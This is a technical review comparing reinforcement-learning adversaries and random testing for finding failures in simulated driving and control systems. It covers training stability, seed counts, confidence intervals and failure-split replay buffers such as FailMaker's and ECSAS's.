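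In CARLA, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many failures as random testing, but fewer kinds. Its failures fell into only 2 groups, compared with about 6 for random testing and 10 for G-Model, which uses a generative model to propose tests. Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning similarly tend to repeat one successful attack, so a comparison that reports only the number of failures will make them look better than they are.

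CureFuzz's ranking depends heavily on the experiment. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar situations. One network learns to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights, and a large prediction error means that the fuzzer has rarely met a similar situation. In that paper's experiments, CureFuzz found substantially more failures, and more types of failure, than the best earlier method. But on every task in Kang and colleagues' experiments, it found fewer failures than random testing, although the difference in CARLA was small compared with the variation between runs.

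The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different systems and He and colleagues measured their gain against an earlier fuzzer. CureFuzz also triggered crashes from a wider range of starting situations in CARLA than any other method. In BipedalWalker, however, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, which is also the number of starting inputs, so it may have hit a limit in the program rather than run out of failures to find.

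The study by Kang and colleagues shows that random testing is a harder baseline to beat than you would expect from how often earlier studies left it out. They did not include an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether one would beat random testing.

Random testing does well here partly because the tested controllers fail fairly often. Their failure rates under random testing were 1.1% in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. At about 2,400 CARLA tests in 12 hours, random testing would need about 50 hours to find one failure in a driver that fails once in 10,000 tests. A trained adversary could be far more useful against such a driver, if it can learn before it has seen a failure.

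### PPO, TD3 and SAC on equal terms

None of these comparisons includes PPO, TD3 and SAC adversaries trained against the same system. Sharif and Marijan came closest, but they left out SAC and used PPO and TD3 adversaries to attack different drivers.

Results from ordinary tasks, such as the simulated robots on which the inventors of TD3 and SAC tested their algorithms, are a poor substitute for direct comparisons of adversaries. In the 2021 experiments, the PPO driver was off the road for almost the whole test (a score of 0.99) when it shared the junction with other learned drivers, but PPO produced the best adversary at that junction. Sharif and Marijan also found that TD3 trained better drivers than DDPG, yet at the T-junction the DDPG adversary's collision score, which can be read as collision time or damage, was three times that of the TD3 adversary. A driver has to avoid mistakes for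 a whole episode, while an adversary may need only one well-timed move.

A fair test would give all three algorithms the same frozen driver, continuous controls and reward, with random testing as a baseline and several seeds for each. It would also need to limit each algorithm to the same number of either simulated steps or hours. The choice matters because, with the settings in their original papers, DDPG updates its networks once per simulated step and PPO about once every six steps. TD3 and SAC typically update about as often as DDPG. A limit on steps ignores the time the extra updates take. Under a limit on hours, that time would matter a great deal in MountainCar, where random testing completed about 14 episodes a second, and much less in CARLA, where one test took about 18 seconds.

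## How stable is training, and how much simulation does it need?

People use "stable" to describe different properties of training. It can mean that the return climbs steadily within a run instead of collapsing partway through, that runs with different seeds reach similar results, that an algorithm still works after someone changes its learning rate or network size, or that a trained policy still works in a scenario it has never encountered. An algorithm can do well on one of these and badly on another, so "PPO is stable" means little unless you know which one the speaker means.

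Nearly all the evidence comes from training drivers and robots rather than adversaries, so it shows how the algorithms behave but only indirectly how well they would find failures.

### Collapse within a run

Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, measured how far a driver's score falls after its peak. They trained drivers to cross a junction without traffic lights, using five seeds per algorithm. They took the gap between the best saved copy of a driver and the average of the last ten, and divided it by the score of a near-optimal reference driver. The drop was 0.11 for DQN and 0.95 for a version of DDPG adapted to discrete actions. All scores were negative, so if the reference driver scored −100, a drop of 0.95 would take a driver from −110 at its best to −205 at the end. Xie and Liu suspect that errors in DDPG's actor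 and critic reinforced each other, a problem TD3 was designed to reduce.

The algorithm that collapsed also learned faster, peaking after roughly 850,000 simulated steps, compared with 2.4 million for DQN. Its best drivers were also safer, crashing in 26 of 20,000 test journeys compared with 79 for DQN's, but they had to be saved before performance collapsed.

A late collapse in training probably matters less to a tester than to a driver's developers. If the simulator records every failure episode, the tester still has those records even when the adversary can no longer cause the failures. The collapse matters more if the tester wants to reuse the adversary against the next version of the system.

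### Do different seeds agree?

Two driving studies from 2025 used ten seeds per algorithm. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) trained driving agents to choose manoeuvres on a motorway, rewarding them for reaching the goal and penalising them otherwise. After a million steps, A2C and DQN gave consistent results across seeds, while PPO and a variant of DQN did not. A2C was also the most successful, although Sharif and Marijan's A2C driving agents had stood still.

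I would not write PPO off on this evidence, because something else may have gone wrong.

In a warm-up on a single braking scenario, PPO reached the goal less than 1% of the time after 200,000 steps. A random policy reached it 53% of the time on test scenarios of the same type. A trained policy that does worse than a random one suggests a problem with the settings or the set-up.

In Yu, Wang and colleagues' *BIDA* (2025), training converged for PPO, SAC and trust region policy optimization in CARLA motorway and T-junction scenarios, and SAC earned the most reward. Each algorithm had 100,000 updates, but PPO and SAC may have used different amounts of simulation. Despite its higher training reward, the SAC driver had 61 collisions in 200 motorway test episodes. SAC also beat PPO in *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), with a return of 134.5 against 65.5 in another driving simulator. PPO's return rose slowly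 there, so the gap depends partly on when training stopped.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* reports contrary results. Without an adversary, its PPO drivers completed every left turn across traffic, while SAC drivers completed 89% and TD3 drivers 87%, with spreads of 9 and 11 percentage points between runs. When an adversary slightly distorted what the drivers observed, PPO's collision rate rose to 82%, with a spread of 0.3 points, and TD3's rose to 58%, with a spread of 24. The PPO runs gave similar results, but the drivers they produced were easy to make crash.

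Almost all of TD3's 24-point spread came from training. With the reported 500 test episodes per run, chance would move a measured collision rate near 58% by only about 2 points. PPO's spread is oddly small, because even identical policies would differ by about 1.7 points on separate random episodes. The runs probably faced the same test traffic. The reported average of 82.17% can't come from five runs of 500 episodes, which would give a multiple of 0.04%. It would fit 493 collisions in 600 episodes, so the table may be based on fewer runs than the five described.

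Testers want adversaries trained with different seeds to give similar estimates of how easily the system fails but to find different crashes, since repeats add nothing to the list of faults. The differences between Kuutti and colleagues' runs were useful for that reason.

### Changed settings and new scenarios

Robotics researchers often describe PPO as easy to tune. This matters because an algorithm that works well only within a narrow range of settings takes more expertise to use on a new task, as Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They did about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks with randomly drawn settings, and judged each algorithm on its whole range of results instead of its best one. They drew the settings from a range centred on values already tuned for SAC, which probably favours SAC over PPO.

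PPO was very sensitive to its settings in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compared algorithms at generating sequences. SAC was fairly stable there but performed poorly on average, while PPO's best runs did well on one of the tasks. A tester who can try many settings might reasonably prefer PPO in that situation.

How well an agent performs in a new scenario seems to depend more on its training scenarios than on its algorithm. Abdelhamid and colleagues trained A2C drivers on different mixtures of scenarios and tested them on four kinds of scenario. The table shows how often each driver reached its goal.

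| Training scenarios | Car ahead brakes | Car cuts in | Car ahead swerves away, revealing a braking car | Recorded real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: keeps lane and speed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Car ahead brakes | 95.5% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 70% |
| All three dangerous types | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54% | 70% |
| Dangerous types, easy cases and real traffic | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% | 82% |

The driver that trained only on braking cars did far worse in the other two dangerous scenarios. In recorded traffic, every driver in the table did worse than one that kept its lane and speed. PPO's reversal between Sharif and Marijan's two junctions suggests that adversaries may have the same problem.

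Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied physical properties such as mass and friction during training on 18 simulated control tasks (*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*). This could help PPO, SAC and a planning method cope with changed physics, and none of the three consistently gained more than the others. If an adversary fails on a new road, varying the training roads is therefore worth trying before replacing the algorithm.

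### Simulated steps and running time

Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC usually need fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO runs well on many simulators at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reaches the usual conclusion that PPO is suited to simulations that take little compute, and off-policy methods to settings where interaction is slow or expensive.

Training time depends heavily on simulation speed. At 20 steps a second, 20 million steps take about 11.6 days. At 10,000 steps a second, they take about 33 minutes. Kuutti and colleagues' 100,000 adversarial episodes covered more than 8,000 simulated hours at 25 decisions a second, which is at least 720 million steps. That would take over a year at the slower speed and 20 hours at the faster one.

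The updates take time as well. If simulation and learning take turns,

running time = steps ÷ steps per second + updates × time per update

Suppose PPO needs 20 million steps and an off-policy algorithm needs 2 million. The off-policy algorithm makes one update per step, each taking 5 milliseconds. PPO makes one large update per 10,000 steps, each taking 50 milliseconds.

| | 20 steps a second | 10,000 steps a second |
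|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million steps | 11.6 days | 35 minutes |
| Off-policy, 2 million steps | 31 hours | 2.8 hours |

The off-policy algorithm is nine times as fast with the slow simulator but five times slower with the fast one, where it spends nearly all its time on updates.

In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), PPO completed 200 million steps in about 22 minutes, while SAC took about 12 hours. Hamed and colleagues found that SAC generally needed fewer steps than PPO, but that PPO with parallel simulators often reached a good policy sooner. Their plots of running time emphasise the best of six runs, which makes any algorithm whose runs vary a lot look better than it typically is.

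### TD3 in thousands of simulators

Off-policy learning can avoid these slow updates. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) ran TD3 on up to thousands of simulated robots at once and replaced frequent small updates with a few very large ones. Each update draws 32,768 transitions. With two updates per 4,096 new steps, the algorithm uses each transition about 16 times on average, compared with 64 for the original DDPG. FastTD3's critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of only their average.

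FastTD3 solved a range of tasks from a humanoid robot set in under three hours on one graphics processor. Earlier algorithms had failed to solve many tasks in that set in 48 hours. FastTD3 also took less time than PPO to learn to walk, especially on rough ground with varied physics. With only three runs per task, these results are little evidence of how consistent training is across seeds.

Later work supports the gain in speed, though mainly for complicated robots. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to SAC, using a larger network and limiting the size of its weights and gradients. FlashSAC performed about as well as PPO on grippers and four-legged robots, and much better on humanoids and robot hands. It trained a humanoid to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, while PPO took three hours. FastTD3 often failed or fell behind in the same experiments. PPO did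 particularly poorly with a single slow simulator.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) found a smaller benefit. With 8,192 parallel simulators, their modified SAC matched PPO's return on four-legged robots and exceeded it on humanoids. But SAC took longer to run, and its results varied more between seeds. It also made 200 updates for every 20 of PPO's and needed larger networks.

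Controlling one car's acceleration is much simpler than controlling a humanoid, so an adversary with only that task may gain little from switching away from PPO when simulation is fast. Switching could help more if the reward is sparse. In *FlashRFCL* (2026), robots learned from sparse rewards and one demonstration per task. FlashSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 over five seeds, and PPO failed completely. PPO could use the demonstration only to choose starting states, while the two off-policy algorithms could also learn from its transitions.

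Fast simulation also leaves an algorithm less time to reuse the data in its replay buffer. At 20 steps a second, a collision stays in a buffer of a million transitions for about 14 hours. At 10,000 steps a second, it's gone after 100 seconds, and an algorithm that makes few updates may have sampled it only a few times. Kim and colleagues got better results by enlarging the buffer to 10 million transitions, but 50 million slowed learning because the newest data was sampled less often.

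The robot simulators run thousands of copies on a graphics processor, and safety testing adds another obstacle because the system under test must run in every copy too. That's easy for a small network such as Kuutti and colleagues' followers. A driver that needs camera images takes much more computation, and a compiled program like the ACAS X prototype may not run on a graphics processor at all. For such systems, the left-hand column of the table above is still the realistic one, and saving simulated steps matters most.

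### Small choices that change the ranking

FastTD3's inventors soon reversed several of their recommendations. In May 2025, they found that using the smaller of two critics' predictions, as TD3 does, generally helped, and that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, brought no significant gain. In December, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used layer normalization and found that averaging the two predictions worked better. Their SAC variant, which had been unstable and slower than FastTD3 in May, slightly outperformed FastTD3 on several tasks after these changes and more tuning.

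Even the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can affect how much results vary. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compared two versions of PPO that differed only in their optimizer, each on 80 control problems with known best scores. One version's results had 2.6 times the variance of the other's. The very small p-value reported for this difference probably overstates the certainty, because the study's test for unequal variances is unreliable on skewed results, and distances from a best possible score are often skewed.

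Time limits are also easy to overlook. Sabatini and colleagues had to stop SAC from treating a robot that ran out of time like one that had fallen over, because the mistake distorted the critic's targets. In adversarial testing, the right treatment depends on why the limit exists. If the test really lasts 100 steps, the final target should include no future reward. If the limit only keeps the simulation short, the target should include the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed.

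In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that the random seed and code details could change the results of deep reinforcement learning. In one example, they split ten runs of the same algorithm, with identical settings, into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that most of PPO's improvement over its predecessor came from code details such as reward scaling rather than from the clipped objective. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed under this kind of analysis.

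Practice has improved, but unevenly. Recent studies typically use three to ten seeds and show the spread, and a few, such as Kleuker and colleagues', also sample the settings. Results from three seeds can still be badly misleading. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) lists three DQN runs on a simulated moon landing with returns from −31.6 to 180.0, and the lowest-scoring run ended in a crash.

### How little one test proves

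Suppose a trained adversary makes the system fail in about 35% of 50 independent episodes. One standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If an adversary causes failures in 35% of 50 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 23% to 49%. If a second adversary caused failures in 50% of its 50 episodes, the interval for the 15-point difference would run from roughly −4 to 34 points, so the two could be equally good. Estimating the first adversary's rate to within about 3 points either side would take nearly 1,000 episodes.

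The episodes must also be independent, so 50 identical episodes from a deterministic adversary count as a sample of one.

Even a perfect measurement would describe only one trained adversary. Suppose the true failure rates of adversaries from different seeds have a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 35%. The standard error of the average then depends mainly on the number of training runs:

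| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 7.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.7 points |

Twenty times as many test episodes barely help, while four times as many training runs halve the error.

The number of seeds needed to compare two algorithms follows from the spread between runs, σ, and the difference to detect, Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

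n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed for language-model training, where the spread was about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per version, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. With a spread of 24 points, like that of the TD3 drivers under attack, detecting even a 10-point difference would take about 90 seeds per algorithm.

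Pairing the runs can reduce these numbers. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared two A2C agents in a small grid world, using the same seeds and maps for both. About ten pairs were enough to detect a difference of 10 points in the final success rate. But detecting the same difference from a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task took about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation. A tester who records only whether each adversary exceeded some crash rate could lose information in the same way.

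### What a fair comparison must hold equal

All the adversaries need to attack the same frozen system and act on the same information. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, an agent with memory beat a smaller agent without memory by 25 points, but a memoryless agent of equal size came within 3.3 points once it could observe the current time step. Knowing the time step is similarly useful to an adversary near the end of a 100-step episode, so a recurrent adversary might win merely because its memory lets it count steps.

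A controlled comparison of algorithms must use the same reward for each, but that reward may favor one of them. When Seo and colleagues trained FastTD3 with a walking reward tuned for PPO, the robot made abrupt arm movements, and PPO learned to walk too slowly with a reward tuned for FastTD3. Repeating a comparison with two or three reasonable rewards would show whether the ranking depends on the reward.

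Each algorithm should get the same number of tuning runs, with those runs counted towards its budget. Plotting the failures found against both simulated steps and hours is worthwhile, because the algorithms can rank differently on the two. Action limits, starting conditions and the rule for detecting a failure must also match across methods, as the false advantage over random testing in the MORLOT experiments showed.

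Testers should use one set of episodes to choose the best saved copy of an adversary and another to measure it, as Xie and Liu did with their drivers. If 20 saved copies all have a true failure rate of 35% and each gets its own 50 test episodes, the best will score about 48% by luck alone.

Repeated long training runs are hardest to carry out when the simulator is slow. At 20 steps a second, one simulator would need about 231 days to complete twenty runs of 20 million steps each for a single algorithm.

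## How can a replay buffer be rebalanced towards failure episodes?

When simulation is slow, a tester wants to learn as much as possible from each recorded collision. But with uniform sampling, an off-policy algorithm replays a collision no more often than an uneventful step. In the two-car example, where one transition in 10,000 is a collision at first, a batch of 256 transitions contains 0.0256 collisions on average, or about one every 39 batches. The other batches contain only zero rewards. Training on them can pass existing value estimates back to earlier moves, but it adds no new information about crashes.

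Transitions from failure episodes are less rare than collisions. One episode in 100 ends in a crash, so if those episodes last close to the full 100 steps, they supply about one transition in 100. If the algorithm draws half of each batch from them, the batch contains 128 of their transitions, including 1.28 collisions on average, which is 50 times as many as before. If crashes come after only 20 steps, the average is 6.4. The other transitions in that half are the moves that led up to the crashes, and the critic has to learn their values too.

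### Prioritized experience replay

The best-known alternative to uniform replay doesn't use outcomes at all. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replay a transition more often if the critic predicted it badly. The prediction error δ is the target minus the critic's estimate, and each transition i has the priority

p_i = |δ_i| + ε

where ε is a small constant that gives even a perfectly predicted transition some chance of replay. The algorithm samples transition i with probability

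P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 it is proportional to the priority. Sampling some transitions more often also changes the averages that the critic learns. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each error by an importance weight

w_i = ( 1 / (N · P(i)) )^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. At β = 1 the weights fully cancel the uneven sampling. For this version of the method, Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. They also divided the weights by the largest one, so that no weight exceeds 1.

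Suppose a buffer holds one collision with an error of 1 and 9,999 ordinary steps with errors of 0.01. At α = 0.6, the algorithm samples the collision 16 times as often as uniform replay would, or an average of 0.4 times per batch of 256. The collision's importance-sampling weight is 0.33 at β = 0.4, so early in training it has about five times its usual influence. At β = 1 its weight is 0.063, and it has the same total influence as under uniform replay, but spread over many small updates to the critic instead of a few large ones.

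Schaul and colleagues illustrate the benefit of prioritized replay with a task whose reward, like a rare failure, is seldom reached. The agent must choose correctly between two actions in each of n successive states, and a wrong choice ends the episode, so random play reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the longest chains of states, prioritized replay cut the number of updates needed to learn the values by orders of magnitude. On 49 Atari games, it raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level.

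They also tried prioritized sampling on a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed 99% of the training examples of 0 to 4. Without any information about which digits were rare, prioritized sampling came close to the accuracy of a network whose errors on the rare digits counted 100 times as much. This suggests that prediction error can be used to pick out rare events without labels marking them as rare, at least where those events are learnable.

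But a transition can have a large prediction error without being part of a failure. If the critic gives a half-finished manoeuvre a value of 0.9 and the follower then brakes in time, the error is about −0.9, almost as large as that of an unexpected crash. Replaying this near miss helps correct the inflated value, but a prioritized batch can still contain few failures. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds that in high-dimensional continuous spaces, small changes in an observation or action can change the estimated value sharply, even for transitions the agent has already learned well.

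Priorities also go out of date, because the algorithm recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Replaying a crash raises the target for the move just before it, but the buffer still stores that move's old, small error. A lure 40 steps earlier may therefore not be replayed for a long time. Schaul and colleagues suggest also raising the priority of the transition that precedes the replayed one.

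Random outcomes cause a more lasting problem. If an action leads to a crash 1% of the time, the best possible prediction is 0.01, and each crash still produces an error of 0.99 however long training lasts. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases priority on how much the critic could still learn. It trains several networks to estimate both the uncertainty that more data would reduce and the randomness that would remain, and gives high priority to transitions where the first is large relative to the second. On 57 Atari games, this did significantly better than replay prioritized by prediction error.

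### FailMaker's two buffers

Safety tests already label episodes as failures or non-failures, so the replay buffer can use those labels directly. Schaul and colleagues mention a 2015 method for text-based games that stored positive and negative rewards separately and drew a fixed share of each batch from each store. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to adversarial testing. His method, FailMaker, uses MADDPG to train one or more adversaries against a rule-based driver under test.

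FailMaker first stores an episode's transitions in a temporary buffer, because it isn't yet known whether the tested driver will fail. When the episode ends, FailMaker moves all of them to one of two permanent buffers, one for episodes in which the driver succeeded and one for episodes in which it failed. The failure buffer therefore contains the moves that set up a crash as well as the crash itself. Each permanent buffer holds up to a million transitions.

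FailMaker then fills each training batch from both buffers in a chosen ratio. Wachi set the ratio by trial and error, drawing half of each batch from failures for the first 2,500 episodes and three-quarters after that. The increase is surprising because failures become more common as the adversary improves. Once the tested driver fails in 95% of episodes, a three-quarters share underrepresents failures relative to recent experience.

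Each adversary receives a personal reward for ordinary good behaviour, such as reaching its own goal quickly without hitting anything, and an adversarial reward when the tested driver fails. An adversary that rams the driver loses personal reward, which discourages the trivial crashes that a reward for collisions alone produces.

With several adversaries, FailMaker must also identify which ones caused a failure. It reruns the episode with the tested driver and one adversary at a time. Any adversary that alone makes the driver fail is a class 1 contributor. FailMaker then reruns the episode with pairs of the remaining adversaries to find pairs that cause a failure together, and it can go on to larger groups. If the search stops at pairs, three adversaries need at most six reruns, but ten need up to 55, which takes a long time in a slow simulator.

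Finally, FailMaker spreads the reward for a failure over the steps of the episode. It scores each step by

g = exp(−β · distance)

where the distance is between the adversary and the tested driver and β, unrelated to the exponent in prioritized replay, was 2 in the simpler experiments. The main contributor's scores, divided by their sum, become its rewards, so it receives 1 in total. If the distance shrinks from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0 over four steps, the rewards are 0.01, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.66. Other contributors are paid according to their own distances, with a 10% reduction for each higher class.

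These adversarial rewards are dense, but only episodes that end in failure receive them, so an adversary gets none for hovering near the tested driver without making it fail. The distance formula undervalues early preparation, since a move made far from the driver gets almost no reward even if it made the crash possible.

### How much the split buffers contributed

Wachi tested these parts in two settings. In the first, the tested agent heads for a goal in a simple two-dimensional world while keeping its distance from the adversaries. In the second, cars drive along a coastal road in the AirSim simulator, and a very late arrival also counts as a failure. The table shows how often the tested agent failed in 1,000 test episodes.

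| Training method | Simple world, 1 adversary | Simple world, 3 adversaries | Driving, 1 adversary | Driving, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward only | 98.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Personal reward added | 8.6% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Personal reward and split replay | 11.4% | 23.0% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| Personal reward and reward allocation | 60.8% | 74.3% | 42.3% | 56.7% |
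| The same, with contributor identification | 79.6% | 82.9% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Everything | 95.6% | 99.2% | 78.1% | 84.5% |

The high rates in the top row come from ramming. With one adversary in the simple world, the adversary itself failed in 98.0% of episodes when it had no personal reward, but in only 1.0% with the full FailMaker method, which still made the tested agent fail almost as often. In one driving example, the tested car hit a rock, and the adversary touched neither the car nor any obstacle.

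Split replay alone helped little. With one adversary in the simple world, it raised the failure rate from 8.6% to 11.4%, a difference barely larger than chance would produce with 1,000 test episodes each, even before counting variation between training runs. Reward allocation alone raised the rate from 8.6% to 60.8%. Split replay helped more when added last, raising the rate from 79.6% to 95.6%, and the gain was between 12 and 16 points in all four columns.

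A likely explanation is that replaying a failure more often doesn't show which moves caused it. Without reward allocation, the personal reward arrives throughout the episode but the adversarial reward arrives only at the end, so the critic must pass the adversarial reward back one step at a time. With allocation, every transition in a failure episode carries some adversarial reward, so sampling more of them gives the critic more to learn from.

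The table's single-adversary result is hard to explain. Contributor identification has only one candidate in this case, and its rerun contains the same two agents as the original episode. Yet it raised the failure rate by 19 points in the simple world and 23 in the driving test, more than it did with several adversaries. Perhaps the reruns left out the random exploration noise, so that failures caused by a lucky random move earned no reward. Otherwise, the increase may reflect differences between training runs, in which case the 16-point gain from split replay could also be partly luck. Results for several seeds would have settled this, but Wachi doesn't report them.

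### ECSAS and newer variants

*ECSAS* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same buffers with TD3. Its adversary sets the details of a scripted manoeuvre, such as speeds and distances, in a few successive steps. The algorithm collects each episode in a temporary buffer, moves it to a collision or non-collision buffer, and draws half of every training batch from each of those two. The "positive" buffer holds the tested driver's successes in FailMaker but its collisions in ECSAS, so anyone combining code from the two projects should check the labels.

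In a five-step overtaking scenario, the collision rate across test scenarios was about 77 percentage points higher with ECSAS than with random testing. The rate fell when Kang, Guo and colleagues removed the split buffers, and also when they removed a mask that fixes the order of the adversary's choices. The first result is evidence that the split helped, but they don't report how much the results varied between seeds. Training lasted 121 episodes, so the two buffers together held at most 605 transitions from this scenario. The adversary's choices also tended to cluster in one region, which they describe as a problem for future work.

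These two studies are the best evidence on how much outcome-split replay helps an adversary. Srinivasan and colleagues also used failure episodes to balance their TD3 adversary's data, but didn't test the effect of this balancing on its own.

More recent work has often used split buffers for the driver instead. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the adversary learns with PPO and has no replay buffer, while the driver it attacks has two. Attacked steps go in one and normal steps in the other, whatever the outcome, because the adversary's limited attack budget makes attacked steps scarce.

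Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, likewise trained the adversary with a PPO-style update and used two buffers to retrain the driver. The collision buffer holds up to 200 transitions and the other up to 20,000. Each batch of 512 takes 20% of its transitions from the collision buffer, so when both buffers are full, the algorithm draws each transition in the collision buffer about 25 times as often as each one in the other buffer. They ran ablations on the adversary's risk and feasibility signals, but not on the buffers.

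An algorithm can also change how much each transition counts in the loss without changing how often it is sampled. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) does this for a network that predicts how a game will unfold. It groups episodes by their total reward and divides each group's loss by the square root of the group's frequency. If 1% of episodes belong to a rare group, each of them counts about 10 times as much as a common one, and the group makes up about 9% of the total loss. The correction weakens automatically as the rare outcome becomes more common. An adversary could use the same rule without a schedule like the one Wachi found by trial and error.

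### The bias from sampling by outcome

Oversampling failures can make the critic overestimate the probability of failure. Suppose the front car brakes in a certain state and the follower crashes 1% of the time, by chance. The correct value of braking is then 0.01. If half of the recorded outcomes in each batch are crashes, half of the rewards are 1 and half are 0. The critic minimises the squared error, so it learns the average, 0.5.

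Other actions shift by different amounts. If 1% of all transitions in the buffers come from failures and half of each batch does, sampling multiplies the odds of a crash by 99:

| True chance of a crash | What the critic learns |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The actions in this table are still in the correct order, but the differences between their values are badly distorted. An action that crashes the follower half the time is rated only slightly higher than one that does so a tenth of the time. The order can also become wrong when the adversary receives rewards other than the crash reward. Suppose it can choose between braking, which has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and cruising, which has a guaranteed personal reward of 0.2. Cruising is worth 20 times as much as braking, but the biased critic values braking at 0.5, so the adversary brakes.

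Importance weights remove the bias. Each outcome's weight is its true share divided by its share of the batch:

failures: 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

non-failures: 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.98 × 0 = 0.01, the correct value. The true shares must be measured in transitions, not episodes. If 1% of episodes fail but each failure comes after 20 steps instead of 100, failure episodes supply only 0.2% of transitions. The weights should then be about 0.004 and 1.996, and a tester who used 0.02 would overstate the chance of a crash almost fivefold.

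Full weights also cancel the extra emphasis that splitting the buffer was meant to add. In the two-car example, a half-and-half batch contains 1.28 collisions on average, each with a weight of 0.02. Together they count as 0.0256 of a collision, the same as the average uniform batch. The signal is still steadier, because about 72% of split batches contain at least one collision, each with a small weight, whereas only about one uniform batch in 39 contains one, at full weight. A tester could use weak weights at first and strengthen them later, as prioritized replay does with β. The critic updates published for FailMaker and ECSAS contain no such weights.

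Reweighting the loss causes the same bias as resampling. ScenePilot's collision-risk network weights high-risk examples 50 times as heavily as others. If 1% of identical situations ended in a collision by chance, that weighting alone would lead the network to predict about 34%. The estimate can still be used to rank situations, but not as a crash probability.

#### When outcomes are deterministic

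The bias disappears if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose hard braking at a gap of 10 metres always leaves a gap of 9 metres one step later. This transition can appear in both buffers, because whether the follower then crashes depends on what the front car does next. But the reward and next state are the same in both, so the one-step target, r + γQ(s′, a′), is also the same. Drawing more copies from the failure buffer changes how often the critic trains on that target without changing its value.

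Fixing the random seed makes many simulators deterministic, but outcomes can still look random to the adversary. If the follower remembers earlier steps and the adversary can't observe that memory, two situations can look identical to the adversary and end differently. Sensor noise has the same effect. A neural network also has limited capacity, so even with consistent targets it will fit the states it trains on most at the expense of others.

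Some algorithms reintroduce the bias through the target. A target that adds up the rewards of several steps depends on the adversary's later moves, which differ between the two buffers. FailMaker's reward allocation has a similar effect even with one-step targets, because the same move at the same distance earns a reward only if the episode later ends in failure. The critic's estimate therefore depends on the share of failures in the batch, even when the simulator is deterministic.

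#### Keeping the focus without the false frequencies

Prioritized replay has a milder form of this bias. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, split the effect of prioritized replay into two parts. It replays some state-action pairs more often than others, which is usually helpful. For a given pair, it also replays surprising outcomes more often than ordinary ones, which distorts their frequencies.

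In their simplest test, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 2 and a risky action with a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and otherwise no reward. The risky action's average reward is 1. Suppose the critic already estimates this value correctly. A reward of 100 then has an error of 99 and a reward of 0 has an error of 1, so at α = 0.6 the algorithm replays each reward of 100 about 16 times as often as each reward of 0. Rewards of 100 make up 14% of the replayed outcomes instead of 1%, which raises the critic's estimate. In an idealised calculation, the estimate settles at about 5.4 without importance weights and 3.3 with β at 0.4. Both are above 2, so the agent wrongly prefers the risky action until β reaches about 0.7.

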